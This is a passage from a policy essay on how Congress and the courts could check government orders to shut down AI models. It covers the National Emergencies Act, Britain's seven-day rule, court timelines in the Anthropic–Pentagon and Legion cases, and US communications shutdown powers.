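Owning the infrastructure lets the government choose its managers. That strengthens democratic control only if someone other than the official who appoints them can see what they are doing and stop it. A public computing cluster can meet this condition fairly easily. If the legislature sets the rules for access, and universities, auditors and state governments can use the cluster, more people can check what companies and agencies claim, and no single official gains a monopoly.

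The case for a public stake in a developer depends more on who holds the shares. An independent body with a published mandate could vote them openly. Giving them to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, would give that official a second, less public way to pressure a company.

A single national project run by the president's appointees, with classified results and no private competitors, would mostly move power from company boards to the cabinet. The public could even end up with less control, because customers who distrust a company can at least switch to another. To prevent this, Congress would need to set the conditions before the government buys or builds anything. Afterwards, the officials running the systems would have most of the information and a strong reason to resist new limits.

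## Whether a legislature can restrain an emergency power it has granted

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control the president's emergency powers, but it has ended only one emergency in the fifty years since. Supporters of a narrow statute similarly expect Congress to set the terms of a shutdown power and to step in if officials misuse it.

### The National Emergencies Act and *Chadha*

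Many American statutes contain extra powers that the president can use only after declaring a national emergency. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, counts more than 130 such powers, including ones to restrict travel and close communications facilities. Before 1976, a declaration had no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that a Senate committee set up in the early 1970s to study ending an emergency from 1950 found three others still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933.

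The 1976 act, whose current text is in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president to name the statutes he is using and to report what the emergency costs. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every six months, each house is supposed to meet and consider a vote on ending it. Congress also gave itself the stronger power to end any emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in both houses and no presidential signature.

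The Supreme Court undermined that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain. The House then voted to deport him under a clause in immigration law that let either house overrule such decisions. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so the same reasoning ruled it out. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

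Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators and no one else in Congress. Under the original act, the president would have needed the support of about half of one house.

### Fifty years of results

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, about 47 of them still in force. The oldest, on Iran, dates from November 1979. President Bush declared another in 2001 to keep export regulations in effect after the export statute lapsed. Congress passed a permanent export statute in 2018, but the president renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

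All but a handful of the 91 emergencies involve IEEPA, the sanctions law. Presidents have since extended one of these, a 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, to new subjects. A president who wanted to use IEEPA to cut off a model's foreign users might therefore not need to declare a new emergency.

Congress has not held the regular six-month votes either. A Senate committee met twice in 1980 to review the Iran emergency, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until 2005. Congress has never ended an emergency that the president was determined to keep. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden, who had already planned to end the emergency a month later, signed it.

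Congress came closest to restraining an emergency power in a dispute over the southern border. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, the first time by 59 votes to 41 in the Senate, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House tried to override the first veto but got 248 votes, 38 short of the required two thirds of those voting.

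The dispute over tariffs on Canada revealed another weakness, which is that the act's deadlines are only rules of each house, and a majority can change them at any time. *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, from Senator Kaine's office, reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in October 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs, but that the House had already voted to block such challenges. The House did this by deciding that the days of its session would not count as days under the act. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, according to Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted a veto. Nine days after the House vote, Trump dropped the tariffs because the Supreme Court had ruled that IEEPA did not authorise them.

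Congress can still get an emergency measure reversed when the president's own party is divided. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush used an emergency declaration to suspend a law on construction workers' pay in the affected area. Representative George Miller used the National Emergencies Act to force a vote, and some Republicans also objected to the suspension. Bush revoked the suspension after eight weeks, before the vote.

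### Making an emergency end by default

Under the present act, an emergency continues if Congress does nothing. Most reformers want it to end unless Congress votes to continue it. *Reality Check*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, recommends short grants of power that only the legislature can extend. This is compatible with *Chadha* because the expiry date is part of the original law. Congress would still need a joint resolution to extend the power, but a president who wanted the extension would willingly sign it.

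The proposals differ mainly in how long the president can act alone:

- Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden would end an emergency after 72 hours unless Congress approved it, and each approval would last 90 days, according to Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations*.
- POGO prefers 30 days, followed by yearly votes. The president would also have to explain each declaration, estimate how long it would last and report on it every six months.
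- A 2025 House bill reproduced on congress.wiki allows 20 days on which Congress is in session, which could take well over a month.

Paul and Wyden's bill would not change the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it would not affect most emergencies, or the emergency most likely to be used against an AI company.

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a more demanding system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to September 11. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months, but the next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. After about six months, 21 senators could end an emergency by refusing to renew it, whereas today 34 can keep one going. Ackerman also wanted the opposition party to hold most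 of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, because the president's allies have little reason to look for mistakes.

A small minority could use Ackerman's rule to end an emergency that was still real. That objection is serious in a long war but weaker for AI models. There is less reason to keep a model offline once software companies have had time to fix the flaws it can find, or once a rival model can find them too. So it makes sense for officials to need more support each time they ask for an extension.

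### Britain's seven-day rule

Britain already has an emergency power that ends by default. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, except ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. They can do so only if there is a threat of serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security. The need must also be urgent, ordinary law must be too slow or too weak, and the regulations must be proportionate.

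Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them, and Parliament can also amend them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, so ministers who want more time must make new ones and win another vote. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to be called back.

A British government usually controls the House of Commons, so it would probably win the first vote. It would still have to defend the regulations in public within days, and its MPs would share the blame if the regulations turned out badly.

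But no government has ever used this power. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law, which let them act first and gave Parliament much longer to respond. They made the regulations on March 26, 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until May 4. The strict rule had no effect because the government could use a looser one. The Commerce Department would have the same choice if Congress passed a careful shutdown law but left export law as it is.

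### Evidence from other countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether strong emergency powers help governments cope with disasters. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), they scored countries' constitutions on how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains. They then compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

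More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government more advantages during emergencies. The authors had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

These are correlations, and countries with weak institutions may both grant broad emergency powers and handle earthquakes badly. Natural disasters are also a poor model for a dispute about a jailbreak. But the study counts against the assumption that giving officials more freedom saves lives.

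In *The Bound Executive* (2021), the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed how more than a hundred countries responded to Covid-19. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often placed real limits on national leaders. Posner and Vermeule had predicted that these bodies would mostly defer to them. But the pandemic lasted for years, so this is weak evidence about whether a legislature can act within 18 days.

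### The June order on a calendar

Lutnick did not rely on a declared emergency for his June letter, so even the weak checks in the 1976 act did not apply. Congress has a separate fast procedure for cancelling agency rules, but it excludes rules aimed at a single party. To end the order, Congress would have had to pass an ordinary bill, which needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature.

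The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a bill on chip exports, offers another model. The Commerce Department would have to wait at least 30 days before licensing the sale of advanced AI chips to China and five other countries. Two committees would receive the application, the analysis behind it and a technical assessment, including any differing view from the Director of National Intelligence. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

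The table applies each rule to an order issued on Friday, June 12. It assumes that each house uses all the time it is allowed and that, under the emergencies act and the seven-day rule, members or officials start the process in Congress the following Monday.

| Rule | When the order starts | What Congress can do | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as in June | June 12 | Pass an ordinary bill, subject to filibuster and veto | The order lasts until Commerce lifts it |
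| National Emergencies Act | June 12 | Pass a resolution by July 21, subject to veto | The emergency lasts until June 12, 2027, and the president can renew it |
| Seven-day approval, as in Britain | June 12 | Approve the order by June 21 | The order lapses after June 21 |
| 30-day wait, as in the AI OVERWATCH Act | July 12 | Block the order before it starts, subject to veto | The order takes effect |
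| 30-day window with immediate effect | June 12 | Block the order by July 12, subject to veto | The order stays in force |

The emergencies act would have been too slow to stop the controls. Even if both houses had met every deadline, the resolution would have reached Trump three weeks after the controls ended, and he could then have vetoed it.

A 30-day wait suits a chip sale, because the seller loses only some time and Congress cannot get the chips back once they have gone, but a shutdown order that took a month to start would be useless in an emergency. If the order took effect at once, Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, says the bill's procedure copies the one used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President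 Reagan's veto on missiles for Saudi Arabia. The review did make Reagan drop some of the missiles from the deal before that vote, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would likewise give members evidence and time to object.

Only the seven-day rule could have ended the June shutdown early. Without approval, the models could have returned after about nine days. Lutnick would also have needed the votes of the members who sent him twelve questions on June 18, so he would have had a good reason to answer them by the weekend.

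Congress might well have approved the order anyway. Republicans controlled both houses, and frightened legislators tend to say yes. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised military force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It set no end date, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation two decades later, so an approval needs its own expiry date.

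Officials could also avoid a vote by shutting a model down for six days, or by lifting an order on the seventh day and issuing a new one. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid repeat orders on the same facts and require a report even on orders that had ended.

### What Congress has done since June

So far, Congress has mostly asked questions. The June 18 letter came from four individual members, who could not compel an answer. The July hearing produced testimony from Kessler but not the evidence.

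Several bills would give Congress more information, but not all of them cover shutdown orders. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as De Mooy describes it, would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious AI incident. That would help with a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but Commerce would not have to tell Congress that it had ordered a model offline. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to report such an order to Congress within three days.

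De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on the models it reviews, and to tell the public promptly when a review leads to a restriction. She adds that "a transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion", and the six-month reviews under the 1976 act fit that description. She proposes notifying an inspector general or Congress when officials fail to report. If they keep failing, their authority would end unless Congress renewed it, so they would have more to lose from silence than Congress would.

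### The new majority and the veto

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will choose the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas. For at least two years, the election will give Congress something like the opposition-led oversight that Ackerman wanted to write into law.

Congress could use subpoenas to learn much of what remains unknown about June. The administration might resist handing over the National Security Agency's findings, and court fights over subpoenas can outlast a Congress. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, in 2019 and waited two years for his testimony. But Amazon and Anthropic cannot claim executive privilege, so a committee could ask Amazon for its report and its record of the calls.

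It is not clear that anyone will ask about the June order. The plans Lau and colleagues describe cover chip exports, government surveillance and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, but not the order. Lutnick will still face questions, because House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to his family influenced his decisions.

Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, while Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint panel of both houses. Some incoming chairs oppose a new House panel because they want to keep their jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled one out as of October. One practical argument for a single committee is that the June order involved export control, hacking and intelligence, which different committees oversee. A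 new AI caucus in the House plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail, but as an informal group it cannot demand documents.

Changing the law is much harder than investigating. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only four Republican senators voted to end the Canada emergency. Twelve Republican senators opposed the border emergency in 2019, which would now be enough in the Senate, but only 14 House Republicans voted to override the veto that followed.

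Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, thinks Trump would almost certainly veto any bill that reduced his powers, and expects no legislative solution while he is in office. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026), written after the election, still urges the new Congress to start constraining emergency powers. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that in September Senator Kennedy thought passing an AI bill in that period would probably be impossible.

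If Lieu's bill gets a vote, its lack of an expiry date will matter, because a president who wants a new shutdown power has to accept the limits that come with it, but once he has the power he can veto any limits Congress tries to add. Trump has less reason than most presidents to accept limits in exchange for the power, because the Commerce Department can keep using export law. Congress would probably have to restrict that law in the same bill and attach the bill to legislation he needs, such as the annual defence or spending bills.

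## Whether courts can check a shutdown order in time

A court can stop an unlawful order without a vote in Congress, and the president cannot veto its decision. In the best-known American example, the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the order. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike planned for the next day would have interrupted the supply of steel for weapons. The companies sued that night. One judge refused to intervene on April 9, and another ruled for the companies on April 29. An appeals court put that ruling on hold a day later. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

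### Jackson's three categories

Truman claimed that the Constitution itself gave him the power, as president and commander-in-chief. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

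1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends on the circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the same subject.

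Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had chosen other methods.

Lutnick cited a statute in his June letter to Anthropic, so he would argue that his order falls into the first category. If export law does not cover hosted access, the order would probably fall into the second. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, but leaving a bill unfinished does not count as refusing the power. Congress could put future orders in the third category by making one procedure the only lawful way to issue them, as the FRONTIER Act would do for catastrophic risks.

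Jackson's categories help a challenger less than they seem to, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Export law also excludes ordinary court review, so a challenger would have to show that Commerce had clearly gone beyond its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

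### The tariff ruling

President Trump's emergency tariffs were a closer parallel to the June order, since he also used an older statute for something new. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA, the sanctions law, did not authorise the tariffs, because the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them.

Of the six, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, did not think the doctrine should apply to foreign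 affairs.

An AI company therefore can't count on five votes for the doctrine, especially since officials would present an export control as foreign policy. It would do better with the argument that won six votes, that ordinary words in a statute do not grant a power Congress never mentioned. That argument suits a dispute over whether answering a prompt is an "export".

The tariffs stayed in force for almost the whole case. A specialist trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them. On April 17, 2026, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, the trade court ordered refunds. The government appealed and also tried to stop the head of the customs agency from having to testify about the timetable, according to International Trade Insights (2026). In June it dropped its attempt to block the testimony. Importers can get their money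 back, though refunds can be slow, but a customer who lost access to a model for three weeks can't recover that time.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had been in court against the government for three months when Lutnick's letter arrived. The case concerned the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, not a shutdown, but it is the best available evidence of how judges treat a national security order against an AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history.

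In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

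Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4.

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9. One designation came under a 2018 act that sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with the two social media orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the law in the California case covers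 only military information systems, while the 2018 act could lead to a ban across civilian agencies too.

On March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The judgment of August 27

Lin made her decision final on August 27. By then the government had filed the documents behind the designation, and she called the record "slim". The record's only rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael assessed the risk while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to do it.

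In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gives the Pentagon a finished copy of the model to run on separate systems, and showed that it cannot access, change or shut down that copy. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. A short conversation with the company's engineers in February could have cleared up the original claim.

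Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds:

- **Retaliation.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing criticism. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government could not show that it would have done the same without the criticism.
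- **Due process.** Anthropic had no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them first. Officials can act before a hearing in a real emergency, for instance to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money, but the government had shown no such urgency.
- **Statutory authority.** The law covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors. He also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any.

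Anthropic lost its claim based on *Youngstown*. Lin found that the company had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

Only part of this would help a company fight an export order like the one in June. The ban on retaliation and the right to a hearing come from the Constitution, so they would still apply. But Lin's finding that the designation was arbitrary was based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover export controls. The government could also argue more strongly that it faced an emergency, because officials in June had a specific report of a jailbreak and had spoken to Anthropic before sending the letter.

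The lawsuit also made the government show its reasons. The public can now read and judge Michael's memo, but still has not seen the evidence behind the June order. Lin said at a July hearing that the record had "gotten worse for the government" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

### The appeals court in Washington

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend it while the case continued. They applied the usual test, considering whether the challenger was likely to win, whether waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon gets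 AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The court promised to move quickly and heard arguments on May 19. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a docket showing that the court then asked twice for more written arguments. It did not rule until September 25, when it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does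 not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The wording of the two laws explains some of the difference. The law before Lin covers a risk that an adversary may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act includes the word "manipulate". The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover open restrictions, according to Anthropic's petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The petition adds that the majority excused the Pentagon's procedural failings because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That standard is worrying because it makes a hearing matter less the more stubborn an official is.

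Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, one designation is void and the other is in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

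A shutdown order would hurt customers and their patients or clients as well as the company, so judges weighing the harms would find it harder to call the company's side "contained". But the government could also argue that lifting the order would put a cyberweapon back on sale, which is more alarming than having to keep an unwanted supplier.

### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the June order in court. Anthropic itself did not sue, although it had two cases under way against the same government. It was negotiating to get its models back, and it publicly thanked the administration for working on the problem.

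Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued in a federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to cancel the order, and said it would also seek an early ruling to suspend it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Lutnick was among the defendants.

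MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, that Fable was integral to building and running its product, and that the order went beyond export law. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors were moving so fast that it could never recover the lost ground. That claim is weakened by Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable from everyone, which meant Legion's competitors had lost it too, though they could have been relying on another company's model.

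The government could also have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, had cut off Legion's American staff. That argument would have been weaker in the case of the Canadian developers, because the order covered them directly.

No judge ruled on Legion's claims. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, and that Legion had dropped its claims by July 7. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer's warning that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

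### How a short order can escape review

Legion would have faced another problem if it had continued, because federal courts can decide only live disputes. Once an order has ended and a judge can do nothing more for the plaintiff, the case is moot and the judge has to dismiss it. An official who expects to lose can therefore withdraw the order and avoid a ruling. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) describes an export-control dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. In May 2021, the plaintiffs asked for an early ruling. Before the judge could decide, the government argued that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of those files.

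Courts recognize two exceptions that could allow such a case to continue. Under the first, a defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed Yonas Fikre, an American, from its No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not ruled out listing him again for similar reasons.

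Legion could have relied on that decision because Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. Lin applied the same exception in the Pentagon case, where the government was still defending its conduct.

The second exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It applies when an order is too short for a court to finish the case and the same plaintiff has a reasonable chance of facing another one. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short, so 18 days would easily qualify. Legion's chance of facing a second order is less certain, though Lutnick's reservation would have helped here too.

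These exceptions only allow a case to continue. A company still has to pay its lawyers for months or years after getting the model back. A small company has little reason to do that, and a large one may prefer to stay on good terms with the officials who regulate it.

### TikTok and a shutdown ordered by Congress

Judges are much less likely to block a shutdown that Congress itself has ordered. A law signed on April 24, 2024, required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business within 270 days, or app stores and hosting companies in the United States would have to stop supporting it. TikTok challenged the law in the federal appeals court in Washington, lost on December 6, and went to the Supreme Court.

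The justices unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect. They assumed that it affected free speech, but found that it did not target what people said and that it served an important interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users. They also gave substantial weight to the judgement of Congress, which had studied the risk and named the company in the law.

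Courts would probably give a shutdown law for AI similar respect, but they might not give it to an order under that law. Congress would be letting an official choose a company later, based on evidence that no legislator had seen. Judges would still need to check whether the official had applied the law properly.

The TikTok case also exposed a gap in enforcement. The app went offline for less than a day. Trump took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. He made no such certification in January, and he kept renewing the delay until a deal moved the American business into a new joint venture a year later.

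No court made the president enforce the law. Judges usually leave it to the executive to decide whom to prosecute, and it is hard to find anyone injured directly enough by the app's survival to sue. Courts can therefore stop an unlawful shutdown much more easily than they can force a president to carry out a lawful one. The delay also gave the president power over Apple and Google, which faced enormous potential fines and had to rely on the attorney general's promise that they would not have to pay. If Congress required the withdrawal of a dangerous AI model, a president could protect a favoured developer in the same way.

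### Days to a ruling

The table counts days from the government's order, or from the signing of the law in TikTok's case. For the tariffs, it counts from the main announcement on April 2, 2025. The table includes a 2020 dispute over the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

| Case | First ruling | Final judgment | Was the measure in force while the case went on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 1 day (refused); 21 days (companies won) | 55 days | Almost throughout |
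| WeChat ban, 2020 | 2 days | None; the government withdrew the ban in 2021 | No |
| TikTok law, 2024 | 226 days | 268 days | No |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days | Almost throughout |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | 27 days | 181 days, in the trial court | Only until the first ruling |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | 35 days | 205 days, with a rehearing request | Yes |
| Legion, 2026 | None | None | Yes, until the order ended after 18 days |

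No court reached a final judgment within 18 days, and only two issued a first ruling in that time. Legion sued 11 days after the order. If its judge had moved as fast as Lin, the first ruling would have come on July 10, ten days after Lutnick lifted the controls. Even if Legion had sued on Monday, June 15, a ruling at that pace would have come on July 2, two days after the controls were lifted.

The judge in the WeChat case could rule quickly because the users challenging the ban had a month to prepare. Trump announced the ban on August 6, 2020, and gave the Commerce Department 45 days to work out the details. A group of users sued on August 21. Commerce published its rules on September 18, and the judge suspended them just before they were due to take effect on September 20, mainly to protect the users' free speech. Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare because Lutnick's order took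 effect at once.

### What a judge can do during and after a shutdown

A judge can still act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days and can be renewed once. But at that stage the judge would have only the accounts of a government official and the company, and most judges would hesitate to put a suspected cyberweapon back online on that basis. They could instead read the secret evidence in private, order the government to produce its technical findings within three days, or let vetted customers use the model in the meantime.

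Who sues also affects how much a judge can do. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge's order should generally go no further than the plaintiffs need. If Legion had won an early ruling, the judge might have restored only Legion's access, while a suit by Anthropic could have brought the model back for everyone.

After a shutdown ends, a court can declare the order unlawful and forbid officials from repeating it. That would matter to the next company but do little for customers who had already lost work, and they are unlikely to be compensated. In 1942 the government ordered American gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful wartime mining. The owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), 16 years after the order, the Supreme Court refused because the government had stopped them from using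 their mines but had not taken the mines for itself. A company that sought compensation for having to switch off a model would face the same objection.

Congress could fix much of this when it writes a shutdown law. It could set a deadline like the one for emergency wiretaps, let customers as well as the developer take part in the case, and give both a right to modest compensation for an unlawful order. Compensation would help pay for the lawsuit. It would also let the court decide the case after the model came back, because a claim for money does not become moot when an order ends.

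## How governments have used powers to cut off communications

Court deadlines and compensation help only if officials follow the rules when they are in a hurry. AI shutdown orders are too new to show whether officials would. But governments have ordered private companies to close telegraph, telephone, radio and internet services for more than a century, and some of those powers had limits much like the ones now proposed for AI.

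### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is 47 U.S.C. 606 in the U.S. Code, lets a US president close private communications systems or put them under government control. The rule for radio is looser than the rule for wires:

- **Radio.** The president has to proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency". The president can then close any station or let a government department use it, and the law sets no end date.
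- **Wires.** The president has to proclaim a war or a threat of war. According to the text in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the power ends six months after the danger does, or earlier if Congress passes a concurrent resolution.

Congress probably can't end these powers early by concurrent resolution, because the *Chadha* ruling made such resolutions useless for this purpose. The law requires "just compensation" for owners when a department uses their equipment, but does not clearly require it when the president only closes a station. The owners of gold mines closed in wartime lost in court over the same distinction.

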